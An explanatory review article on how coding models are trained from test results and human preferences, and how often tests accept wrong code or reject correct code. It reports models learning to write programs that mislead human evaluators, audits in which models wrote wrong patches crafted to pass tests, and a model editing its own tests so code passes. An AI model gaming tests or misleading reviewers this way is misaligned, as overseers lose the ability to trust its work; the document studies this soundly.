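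The annotators hadn't become lazier. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them.

The annotators' tests became less useful after the reinforcement learning. Before it, a wrong program typically failed the first test an annotator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of an annotator's tests. One annotator declared a program correct with full confidence after it passed their four tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the full suite. In another case, the annotators rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full suite, and accepted the later model's, which passed 26.8%.

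That second case also shows how readability affects annotators' judgements. The earlier program put its main decision in a small separate function called `check`, where the annotators easily found the error. The later program had no such function and used nested loops and conditions instead. Across the wrong programs, Wen and colleagues found fewer separate functions and more branching after the reinforcement learning. Annotators who couldn't follow the logic wrote tests instead, which resembled the ones the model had learned to pass.

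The reinforcement learning also reduced the familiar mistakes that annotators looked for first. For the cinema problem, the earlier model wrote a program that checks `b[i-1]` and `b[i-2]`, the notes of the previous two customers, even though the first customer has nobody in front. Wen and colleagues describe this as an out-of-range error. In Python, however, an index of −1 refers to the last item of a list, so the program would read the note of the last person in the queue and keep running. The annotators were still right to reject the program. The later model's program was also wrong, but it had no line that looked so suspicious, and it passed the five tests that an annotator wrote for it.

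In a control experiment, the researchers took the same starting model and rewarded it only for passing all the tests for a problem. On 160 of the 250 problems, its programs became more accurate, the false positive rate rose much less, and the annotators' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The main cause of the extra errors was therefore the weak check used in the original experiment, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

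### How far the result can be trusted

The model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and it failed many of the problems. A model that can solve a problem has less to gain from writing a program that only looks right.

A more important limitation is that the reinforcement learning did not directly use human judgements of code, so the programming experiment resembles RLVR with a poor test suite at least as much as it resembles RLHF. Programs received no extra reward for being easy to read. A reward model trained on real preferences might favour clear code, which might reduce or eliminate the drop in readability. It could also learn to favour things that mislead people, such as confident comments.

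The statistical evidence is thin too. Nine of the ten annotators made more errors on the later programs, and a test of the average increase gave p = 0.049. If the reinforcement learning had made no difference to error rates, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in twenty. The effect probably exists, but with only ten annotators, its true size could be well above or below 14 points.

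Annotators earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $4 for one given with 75% confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. An annotator with no idea whether a program was correct could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Despite these incentives, most of the additional false approvals came with 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that the annotators knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs, even though doing so would have paid more.

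Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and raised a different objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but argue that flaws in the set-up probably exaggerated the effect, so the study can't show what happens in a standard RLHF system.

Most of Chandna and colleagues' evidence is about the other half of the original study, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The reward model never saw the stories, and the model being trained saw such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. In one version of this experiment, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, changed the prompts and used a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained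 reward while getting worse at the task. They did not repeat the part with human annotators.

They also found two problems in the programming half, but did not rerun that experiment. The software cut off the text of 30% to 35% of the problems because they were too long, so the model sometimes had to write a program without seeing the whole task. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A longer program would be incomplete and would probably receive no reward. The limit therefore favoured dense code without separate functions, the same change that made the annotators' work harder.

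In the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they add that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect on programming. In a reply included in the post, the original researchers argue that widely used training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest developers can. They also say they used flawed rewards deliberately. For programming, the flaws represented the limited time that people have to write tests. They had not rewarded or instructed the model to deceive anyone. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice, and that neither he nor several researchers who cited it had understood it as a study of a deliberately flawed system.

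The length limits could have contributed to the unreadable code, as the critics say, but that would only explain why the model wrote such programs. Annotators who had ten minutes and a working Run button still accepted 47.9% of the wrong ones. The control experiment is also evidence against the limits being the main cause, provided the researchers used the same limits there. They probably did, though this isn't stated, and false positives did not rise by a similar amount.

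### Judging the tests instead of the program

Since people's own tests are weak, a model could write the tests for people to approve, but people would then need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) reports an experiment on this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. The assertions in the study described what should be true of a function's result.

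One of their examples comes from a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model proposed this check, in which `ret` is the function's result:

```
if result:
    close_pairs = [(x, y) for x in numbers for y in numbers
                   if x != y and abs(x - y) < threshold]
    assert len(close_pairs) > 0
```

The check looks reasonable but has two faults. It passes whenever the function returns False, whatever the numbers are, so it would accept a program that always returns False. It also uses `x != y` to compare the numbers when it should compare their positions. For the list `[2.0, 2.0]`, the function should return True because the two numbers are equal and therefore close, but the check ignores equal numbers and reports an error for this correct answer.

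Kaufman and Murali took 26 short functions and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, all written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant judged ten assertions in an online survey and was told to assume that the function was correct. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

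If half of the assertions are wrong, as in the experiment, these rates mean that one programmer's approval raises the chance that an assertion is correct from 50% to only about 59%. This is little protection for anyone who then uses the assertion to label thousands of programs.

Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong. On average, comments made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People did worse with poor comments than with accurate ones, yet poor comments made them more confident than no comment at all (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99). This matters for preference labelling because assistants usually explain their code, and an annotator who is short of time may check the explanation instead of the program.

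In a follow-up, ten programmers described their reasoning aloud. They often compared an assertion piece by piece with the function's written description. People can spot a missing requirement this way, but they can overlook faulty logic when the assertion mentions every requirement. The larger group's ratings fit this explanation. Assertions that people rated as more complete tended to catch more bugs, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

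*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier studies in which both novices and experts also found errors in model-written code hard to detect. But according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), few evaluations of model-written code take human factors into account, and one study of whether models could replace human evaluators compared them with only two people.

The accuracy figures here, including those from the 2026 experiment, also come from code and assertions that older models wrote. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers can end up wrongly rejecting more correct programs than they catch incorrect ones. Suppose that 90% of programs are correct and that people judge them with the error rates Kaufman and Murali measured for assertions. Out of 1,000 programs, people would wrongly reject 234 of the 900 correct ones and rightly reject 49 of the 100 incorrect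 ones, so about five out of six rejections would be mistakes. People may judge whole programs better than they judge assertions, particularly if they can run the programs.

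## How do test results become preference labels?

When a programming task comes with tests, a developer can use the test results to choose the better answer instead of asking an annotator. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe a simple version of this in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. They collected programming problems and tests from the internet, including the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and had the model they wanted to train write eight answers to each problem. A harness extracted the code and ran it. Answers whose output matched the expected results went into one group and the rest into another. The researchers then drew one answer at random from each group and labelled the passing one as better. This gave them about 3,000 preference labels for DPO.

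Training on these labels raised the score of CodeQwen1.5 7B, a small open model, from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. The results also depended on which model had written the answers. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved on all four benchmarks when it learned from its own answers, but got worse on three of them when it learned from CodeQwen's. A likely reason is that a model gains little from being trained to avoid mistakes it doesn't make.

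A problem produces a label only if at least one answer passes and at least one fails. If each of eight answers passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a label is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 34% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. The labels therefore come mostly from problems of medium difficulty for the model. When all eight answers pass, a developer could still get a label by having an annotator or a model judge compare the programs on other grounds, such as speed or clarity.

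Some training methods don't need pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked as good or bad, so a problem could contribute even if all eight of its answers failed. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of KTO but still keeps at most one passing and one failing answer for each problem.

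### Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed

Published methods commonly count an answer as correct only if it passes every test. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, also requires the program to stay within time and memory limits. In the programming tasks of *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which have up to 50 tests each, an answer that fails one test gets the same score as one that fails them all.

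The share of tests passed looks like a fairer measure, but it depends on which tests somebody happened to write. Take the cinema problem again, where the program has to work out whether a clerk can give change for 25-rouble tickets. One wrong program tracks only the total cash, and another answers NO to everything. Suppose the first five tests are these queues:

- 25, 25, 50 (YES)
- 25, 25, 25, 100 (YES)
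- 25, 100 (NO)
- 50, 25 (NO)
- 25, 50, 50 (NO)

A tester then adds two more queues that end in NO: 25, 25, 50, 50, 50 and 25, 50, 25, 50, 50.

| Program | First five tests | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 |
| Tracks only the total cash | 4 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Always answers NO | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 |

With five tests, the program that at least attempts the problem ranks above the one that ignores its input, but with seven tests the order reverses. In both cases, a strict pass/fail rule gives no label for this pair and places the correct solution above both programs.

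It isn't clear what "better" should mean for two wrong programs. In one example from Miao and colleagues, the program should return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. The first program computes the right sum but returns 1 for odd and 0 for even, so it is wrong on every input. The second checks whether the number itself is odd, which gives the right result for 12 and the wrong one for 3. After DPO, the model rated the first program higher. Miao and colleagues present this as a strength, because a fixed rule would score the two equally. A programmer might agree with the model, since changing one character repairs the first program, but ranking by the share of tests passed would favour the second.

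Older reward rules graded failures by type. Miao and colleagues quote a 2022 rule that gives +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for code that doesn't compile. They object that a program with one syntax error gets the same score as one with twenty.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) scores each solution by how many tests it passes, giving more weight to tests that few solutions pass. For each problem, the researchers paired the highest-scoring solution with the lowest-scoring one that compiled, which gave 3,868 pairs. This produces labels even for problems that no solution fully solves. But a test whose expected result is wrong also gets a high weight, because few solutions pass it, so the method relies on earlier screening to remove such tests.

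Nechnech and colleagues test each function in a program separately. They have a model rewrite a known correct solution as several functions, then they remove the function bodies and ask the model in training to fill them in. The harness tests each new function by placing it in the correct solution, so a program that fails because of one function can still earn credit for the others.

The method also found programs that passed the whole test suite even though one of their functions failed its own tests. For one model, these made up 1,428 of 6,573 training examples. The function may contain a bug that the suite missed, the rest of the program may never give it the inputs on which it fails, or the function's own tests may be wrong. Training worked better when the researchers kept these conflicting labels than when they ignored them, which suggests that many of the faults were real.

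### Where the tests come from

Programming contests are the oldest large source of tests, because organisers need them to judge the entrants, but the problems still need some preparation. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed problems that accept several different answers, since a harness that compares the output with one expected result would reject correct programs. They selected tests with unusual and extreme inputs to catch wrong programs. They also dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest open models, failed in all eight attempts, which probably removed some problems with faulty tests and some that were merely hard. The final set had 8,520 problems.

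Existing software projects offer more realistic tasks. Programmers often submit a repair together with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes splitting such submissions into the faulty code, the repair and the tests. A model then builds a container and writes a script that must distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one. The model sometimes wrote scripts that did not really check anything, so the team added automatic detection of such scripts and a second model to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a similar collection, whose pass/fail scripts helped to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking, then Alibaba's flagship model. Tests from real projects can also reject a working repair, because the programmers who wrote them had one particular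 repair in mind.

Models can write many tests for tasks that have none. *CVeDRL* (2026) trains on a public collection of more than 77,000 model-written Python tests. The oracle problem remains, because the model may get the expected results wrong.

### How developers screen generated tests

If a correct program is available, the simplest way to screen tests is to run them on it and discard any that it fails. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a system that does this before every round of grading. Nechnech and colleagues also require each test to call the function in question and depend on its output. After this screening, 83.2% of the functions they could test still had at least one usable test.

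Running tests on a correct program exposes the ones that are wrong, but not the ones that are too weak. For example, `assert n_lists(3) is not None` passes with a correct version of `n_lists` and with nearly every incorrect one. To find weak tests, the harness also needs a program that should fail. The pipeline in *ProgramGym* (2026) runs each test on a correct program, repeats the run to see whether the result changes, and then runs the test on a dummy program that doesn't do the task. Tests that the dummy passes, or that have weak assertions, go back to the model for repair.

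A dummy program is easy to reject. One that returns nothing fails the equality test `n_lists(3) == [[], [], []]`, so that test survives the screen. But the test would still accept `[[]] * n`, and only a broken program with that bug would reveal the gap. *ExecCritic* (2026) comes closer to testing against such programs by rewarding a test-writing model for tests that accept correct repairs and reject incorrect ones written by another model.

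The Qwen team also uses broken programs, but to create tasks rather than to screen tests. It plants bugs in working projects and keeps a bug only if the existing tests fail with it and pass once it is removed. This produced about 800,000 repair tasks. The tests for each task detect its bug, but they might still accept a bad repair. Bugs that the tests don't detect never become tasks, so the model isn't trained to fix them.

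Without a correct program to compare against, developers rely on agreement among generated solutions and tests. *CodeT* (2022) has a model write many solutions and many tests, then groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of solutions in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. Suppose six of ten solutions share a bug and pass the same two tests, while three others pass the same seven. The larger group scores 12 and the smaller one 21, so the smaller group ranks higher. *CodeDPO* (2024) replaces the multiplication with a method based on PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. Passing a highly scored test raises a solution's score, and each test's score depends on the solutions that pass it. According to its developers, this separates good code from bad more finely when there are few samples. The Qwen team keeps the generated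 tests that win a majority vote among independently written solutions.

When the solutions and the tests share a mistake, such as counting every fourth year as a leap year, their agreement is weak evidence that the code is correct. The same applies to agreement between two answers from the same model.

*DSTC* (2024), a preprint on preference training with a model's own tests, reports on a dataset that had already been filtered by self-generated tests. A much larger model, with 236 billion parameters, judged only 48% of the answers in it correct. That figure may be too high or too low because it relies on a model's judgement, but if about half the answers that pass a filter are wrong, the filter provides weak labels.

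*DSTC* addresses this problem by choosing the program and the test together and attaching the test to the code in the training pair. The label then means only that the chosen program passes that test and the rejected one doesn't. In the paper's results table, the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed in 36.9% of pairs, compared with 26.2% for the baseline. (The paper's text describes the 36.9% as pairs in which both programs passed or both failed, which contradicts the table's definition.) If the table is right, most pairs still lacked a clear winner.

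### What developers report doing

Meta kept tests and preference labels largely apart for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared answers from two models and rated the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained on the first two kinds of label and discarded near-ties. Coding accounted for 6.93% of the comparisons.

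Meta used tests for a different purpose, to filter about a million model-written coding dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Llama 3 wrote each solution and the tests for it. If the code failed a syntax check or a test, the model saw the error message and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. However, the model could change its tests as well as its code. For example, if it had written `[[]] * n` and a test that appends to the first list, it could have made the test pass by changing the expected result to `[[3], [3], [3]]`. Meta acknowledged that its checks only approximated correctness.

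Since then, many developers have switched from storing test results as labels to using them directly as rewards (RLVR). *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained this way. It also notes that many of the tests are model-written and unreliable, and that a pass/fail result can't distinguish between two answers that both pass or both fail.

RLVR still compares answers, though less visibly. Chen and colleagues have the model write 8 or 16 answers to a problem and give each a score S of 1 or 0. The training signal for answer i is

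A_i = (S_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58, so training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are identical, so the problem has no effect on training, just as it would produce no preference pair.

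NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) combines the two methods in three stages of reinforcement learning. The first and main stage is RLVR on 21 types of task, including contest programming. In the second, the model repairs real software projects and receives a reward only if the tests pass. The third is RLHF, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of the interaction. Its reward model learned from human preferences, including votes from LMArena. NVIDIA also used this reward model throughout the first stage, so human preferences influenced the model alongside the tests from the start.

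*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a related model whose RLHF stage uses much the same preference data, with a reward model comparing every pair of answers to a prompt. NVIDIA had earlier reported in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that RLVR matched or beat heavy supervised fine-tuning in every area it evaluated. That helps to explain why RLVR has become the larger stage, although NVIDIA compared it with supervised fine-tuning, not with RLHF.

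The Qwen team's March 2026 report describes a similar division of work. Tests supply the rewards for programming tasks. For conversational quality and style, a judging model compares several answers to each request, and the team fine-tunes its model on the ranked results. Web pages need both kinds of evidence, so the harness opens each page in a browser and clicks its buttons, and a vision model judges the screenshots.

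In these reports, developers now mostly use tests, where they exist, to judge whether code is correct. They still use preferences, from people or from models, to judge how an answer reads and how well it follows instructions, and preferences are often all they have for code that a harness can't run. None of the reports gives the share of coding requests judged each way. Most of the detail comes from developers who release their models for anyone to download, and the makers of the leading closed models publish much less about their training.

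### How often is a label from tests right?

A passing answer may be wrong and a failing answer may be correct, so a pair can go wrong in several ways. Let q be the share of answers that are correct, a the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that pass) and b the false negative rate (the share of correct answers that fail). Assume for now that all errors are independent. The share of answers that pass is then

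P = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

A label truly sets correct code above wrong code if the passing answer is correct and the failing one is wrong. The probability of this is

[q(1 − b) / P] × [(1 − q)(1 − a) / (1 − P)]

Suppose 20% of wrong answers pass the tests (a = 0.2) and 5% of correct answers fail (b = 0.05). These are round numbers for illustration, since real test suites vary widely. If the model writes 1,000 answers and half are correct, 475 of the correct answers pass and 25 fail, while 100 of the wrong answers pass and 400 fail. A passing answer is therefore correct in 475 of 575 cases (82.6%), and a failing answer is wrong in 400 of 425 (94.1%). If we pick one passing and one failing answer at random, the chance that the passing one is correct and the failing one is wrong is the product of these two rates, about 78%.

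If only 200 of the 1,000 answers are correct, 190 of those 200 pass, and so do 160 of the 800 wrong ones. Nearly half of the 350 passing answers are now wrong, although the tests' error rates haven't changed.

| What the label does | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets correct code above wrong code | 53% | 78% | 76% |
| Sets one wrong program above another | 45% | 16% | 4% |
| Sets one correct program above another | 1% | 5% | 19% |
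| Sets wrong code above correct code | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The last row barely changes. Among pairs with one correct and one wrong program, right labels outnumber reversed ones by (1 − a)(1 − b) to ab, or 76 to 1 with these rates. The ratio doesn't depend on q. Tests with independent errors rarely rank a wrong program above a correct one. They more often report a difference in correctness between two programs that are both wrong or both correct.

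Preference labels based on test results can harm training when both programs are wrong or both are correct. If one wrong program ranks above another because the tests missed its bug, training favours bugs of that kind. If both programs are correct but one fails its tests because, for example, the sandbox lacks a package, training pushes the model away from working code.

The best way to improve the labels depends on how good the model is. At q = 0.2, cutting the false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the share of correct labels from 53% to 82%, while removing every false negative raises it only to 56%. At q = 0.8, removing every false negative raises the share from 76% to 95%, while the same cut in false positives raises it only to 82%. Developers with a weak model or hard problems should therefore look for stricter tests. Those with a strong model gain more from repairing the harness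 and removing tests that reject correct code.

The same calculation applies to the 48% in *DSTC*. If only 48% of the answers that pass a filter are correct, at most 48% of the pairs that use them as winners can rank correct code above wrong code, even if every losing answer is wrong.

### Where independence fails

Testing errors tend to cluster, which can make labels better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose the tests for one problem in five accept every wrong program, while the tests for the other four accept none. The average false positive rate is still 0.2. With q = 0.2, b = 0.05 and eight answers to each problem, about 96% of the labels would be right, compared with 53% if errors were independent. The useless tests add few wrong labels because they rarely fail an answer, and every pair needs a failing answer. In the few pairs they do produce, the failing answer is always a correct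 program rejected by mistake, and the preferred answer is wrong about four times out of five.

Labels are worse when the tests for a problem catch one common mistake and miss another. Eight answers from the same model will usually include both mistakes, and the label will then rank one wrong program above the other. A project's average false positive rate alone doesn't show whether this is happening.

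A mistake shared by the tests and the answers is worse still. If a model writes a test that treats 1900 as a leap year, every program with the right rule fails it and programs with the model's wrong rule pass. The same mistake then causes both a false positive and a false negative, which reverses the label. The 1% in the last row of the table doesn't account for shared mistakes.

The false positive rate and q also both depend on problem difficulty. On hard problems, fewer of the sampled solutions are correct, so a majority vote is more likely to approve a wrong test. The false positive rate will therefore tend to be highest where q is lowest, which is also where false positives do the most harm to the labels.

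Faults in the test harness can change a result regardless of the quality of the code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists several found while training a coding model. Some projects had not been built completely, and some graders needed a network connection, so correct repairs could fail. In 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the reference repair itself, so an answer could pass whatever the model had written. If such a fault affects every answer to a problem, the problem produces no preference pair. If it affects only some, as a brief network failure might, two identical programs can be labelled winner and loser. *ExecCritic* therefore excludes any attempt affected by an operational error from training.

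The error rates can also change during training because the model learns from whatever the tests accept, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A developer who keeps using values of a and b measured before training may overestimate the quality of later labels.

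## How often do tests accept wrong code or reject correct code?

Suppose a bug gives the wrong result on a share p of a program's possible inputs. A test on one randomly chosen input misses the bug with probability 1 − p, so the chance that k independent random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)^k

Real test suites vary widely in size. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, averages 3.1 tests per exercise, while its extension MBPP+ averages 105.4. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests to each HumanEval problem. The table gives the chance that these numbers of random tests would all miss a bug.

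| Share of inputs that show the bug | 3 tests | 105 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 35% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 47% |

To push the chance of a miss below 5%, a tester needs roughly 3/p random tests, which is about 300 when p is 1%.

Testers don't choose inputs at random, so a real suite can do much better or much worse than the formula predicts. For example, code that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong for three years in every 400, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900. A suite of 105 random years would miss this bug 45% of the time. A tester who knows the full rule needs only one test, 1900. But a tester who sticks to familiar dates may never find the bug, because the code is right for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099.

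*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+. EvalPlus has a language model write some test inputs, then alters them automatically to produce many more. HumanEval+ exposed a significant amount of wrong code that HumanEval's own tests had accepted. But most of the added tests were largely redundant, since the researchers could shrink HumanEval+ to a 47th of its size, or roughly 16 tests per problem, and keep similar effectiveness.

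Repeating a weak test suite doesn't help catch wrong code. Zhang points out that a wrong program that passes the suite once will pass it every time.

A larger test suite can also contain errors. Zhang used MBPP's original tests to train a small model, then examined 2,821 cases in which its programs passed those tests but failed the extra ones in MBPP+. The code was actually wrong in only 47.57% of them. The rest presumably include correct programs that MBPP+ rejected, since users of EvalPlus have reported incorrect tests and reference solutions for individual exercises. The drop in a model's score on a stronger suite can therefore overstate how many wrong programs the weaker one let through.

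### Wrong code that passes

Most recent audits concern repairs to real software. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives a model a bug report and the project it refers to. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the patch passes the tests from the original programmer's repair without breaking older tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that engineers screened in 2024.

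Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch. He had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches meant to pass the tests without being correct, and used the logs of failed attempts to guide two further rounds. In the first version, from June 2026, he reported that the tests accepted a wrong patch for 28.5% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 25% of 16 tasks in R2E-Gym, a public training set. Later work, including Zhang's, cites these figures as a range of 25% to 28.5%.

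Rajan has since corrected the higher figure from 14 of 49 tasks to 11, or 22.4%. For the other three tasks, the only patch that passed was correct, because it was equivalent to the reference fix (the original programmer's repair). He can't recheck the R2E-Gym figure the same way because he didn't store the patches.

Even the corrected figure depends on who writes the patches and what counts as wrong. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see 30 lines of the reference fix, it wrote wrong patches that passed the tests on 28 of the 49 tasks in a single run. Without those lines, its success rate was 32.0%. The original audit's rate falls to 8.2% if only patches that fail on an input described in the bug report are counted. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

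These rates measure how many tasks someone could cheat on. A preference label depends more on how often an ordinary answer that passes the tests is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this for SWE-Gym, another public training set built from bug reports, and *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures it for leading models on five benchmarks. Rajan's latest version adds counts for SWE-smith, a third training set, and for DeepSWE, a recent benchmark that *TestJack* also covers.

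| Passing answers checked | Judged wrong | What it took to call an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 1,854 patches (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.1% | Two models called it wrong, and a script showed that it changed behaviour the reference fix leaves alone |
| Five benchmarks, 4,487 attempts (Yao and colleagues) | 34.4% | It failed a new test that the reference fix passed and that a second model approved |
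| SWE-smith, 5,016 attempts (Rajan) | 6.5% | It behaved differently from the reference fix, and several model reviews called it wrong |
| DeepSWE, 1,344 patches (Rajan) | 0.9% | It differed on a stated requirement, and two model screens and a stricter review called it wrong |

The *TestJack* figures allow an estimate of the false positive rate used in the earlier calculation. Of 8,862 attempts, 4,375 failed the original tests, and Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 of those that passed. If all 4,375 failed attempts were wrong, the original tests accepted 1,545 of 5,920 wrong attempts, or 26%.

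But Rajan notes that *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, compared with 0.9% in his own study. Of his 1,344 passing patches, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference fix on something the instructions required. Only 47 of these failed both model screens. The final review confirmed 12 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The two studies used different models and attempts, but they seem to have found differences about equally often and disagreed mainly about which ones mattered. Rajan describes his count as a lower bound, and no person labelled his cases, so the true rate could be well above 0.9%.

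The SWE-Gym figure has errors in both directions. Its rule only catches patches that break something, so it misses those that leave the repair unfinished, and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. The rule may also have marked some correct patches as wrong. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches it had marked wrong, without seeing the verdicts, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

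### Correct code that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular implementation details. In 26, the tests required behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

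In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose and the description never mentions. A working repair that doesn't use that name fails with an import error. In another problem, the original repair fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

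The rate for the whole benchmark is probably between 16.4% and 59.4%. It would be 16.4% if none of the other 362 problems had such faults. The 59.4% is probably too high because a test that rejects correct repairs makes a problem look hard, so a sample of problems that a model often fails will contain unusually many bad tests.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often the tests in SWE-Gym reject correct repairs. Two models examined whether each condition in the tests might reject a correct repair. For each condition flagged, a coding agent wrote a repair that followed the bug report but differed from the reference fix in the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. The tests rejected at least one reasonable repair in 55% of the 2,001 tasks that the models judged. In a sample of 512 tasks, the rate was 74% among tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% among those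 it sometimes solved.

Deciding whether a repair is reasonable still takes judgement. Two of the researchers, again without seeing the verdicts, reviewed 45 of the suspicious conditions, and both agreed with the models on 33. For tasks that the model sometimes solved, both agreed on 25 of 37. The researchers also tested the repairs more directly by adding the missing requirement to the bug report. The model then solved the repaired tasks 2.1 more times out of eight on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding one sentence raised its score from zero to seven out of eight.

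Tasks that the model never solves produce no preference pairs, and a filter like the one Chen and colleagues used removes many of them anyway. But the filter keeps flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and these can produce misleading pairs.

In one SWE-Gym example, the task is to discourage an old way of loading data, but the bug report doesn't give the text of a warning. The tests require the exact sentence that the original programmer wrote. All eight answers in one group added a warning. Two used that sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. A label from this group could rank one working fix above another only because of its wording.

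The false negative rate counts answers, not tasks, so it differs from the share of tasks with a bad test. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring it on 20 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved. When they switched off the disputed conditions, 30% of the previously failing answers passed. Some of these answers may still have been wrong in ways the remaining tests missed.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repairs

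After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. This time, an automatic filter screened the whole public set and flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same way, so any broken tasks among them would raise the rate.

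However, "broken" includes tasks that accept wrong code as well as tasks that reject correct code. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' estimate falls to 24.7% and the agents' to 23.3%, which is a better guide to how often the benchmark rejects correct work.

Two other reviews give similar figures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of the full set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review led by Scale AI for a revised edition of the benchmark. The reviewers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. That total includes any task with a change to one of its own files, and more than half of the changes concerned the grading software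 or the container. Only 156 tasks, or 21%, had tests that required something the instructions left out or contradicted. The reviews used different methods, so a rate of between a fifth and a quarter looks fairly solid for this benchmark.

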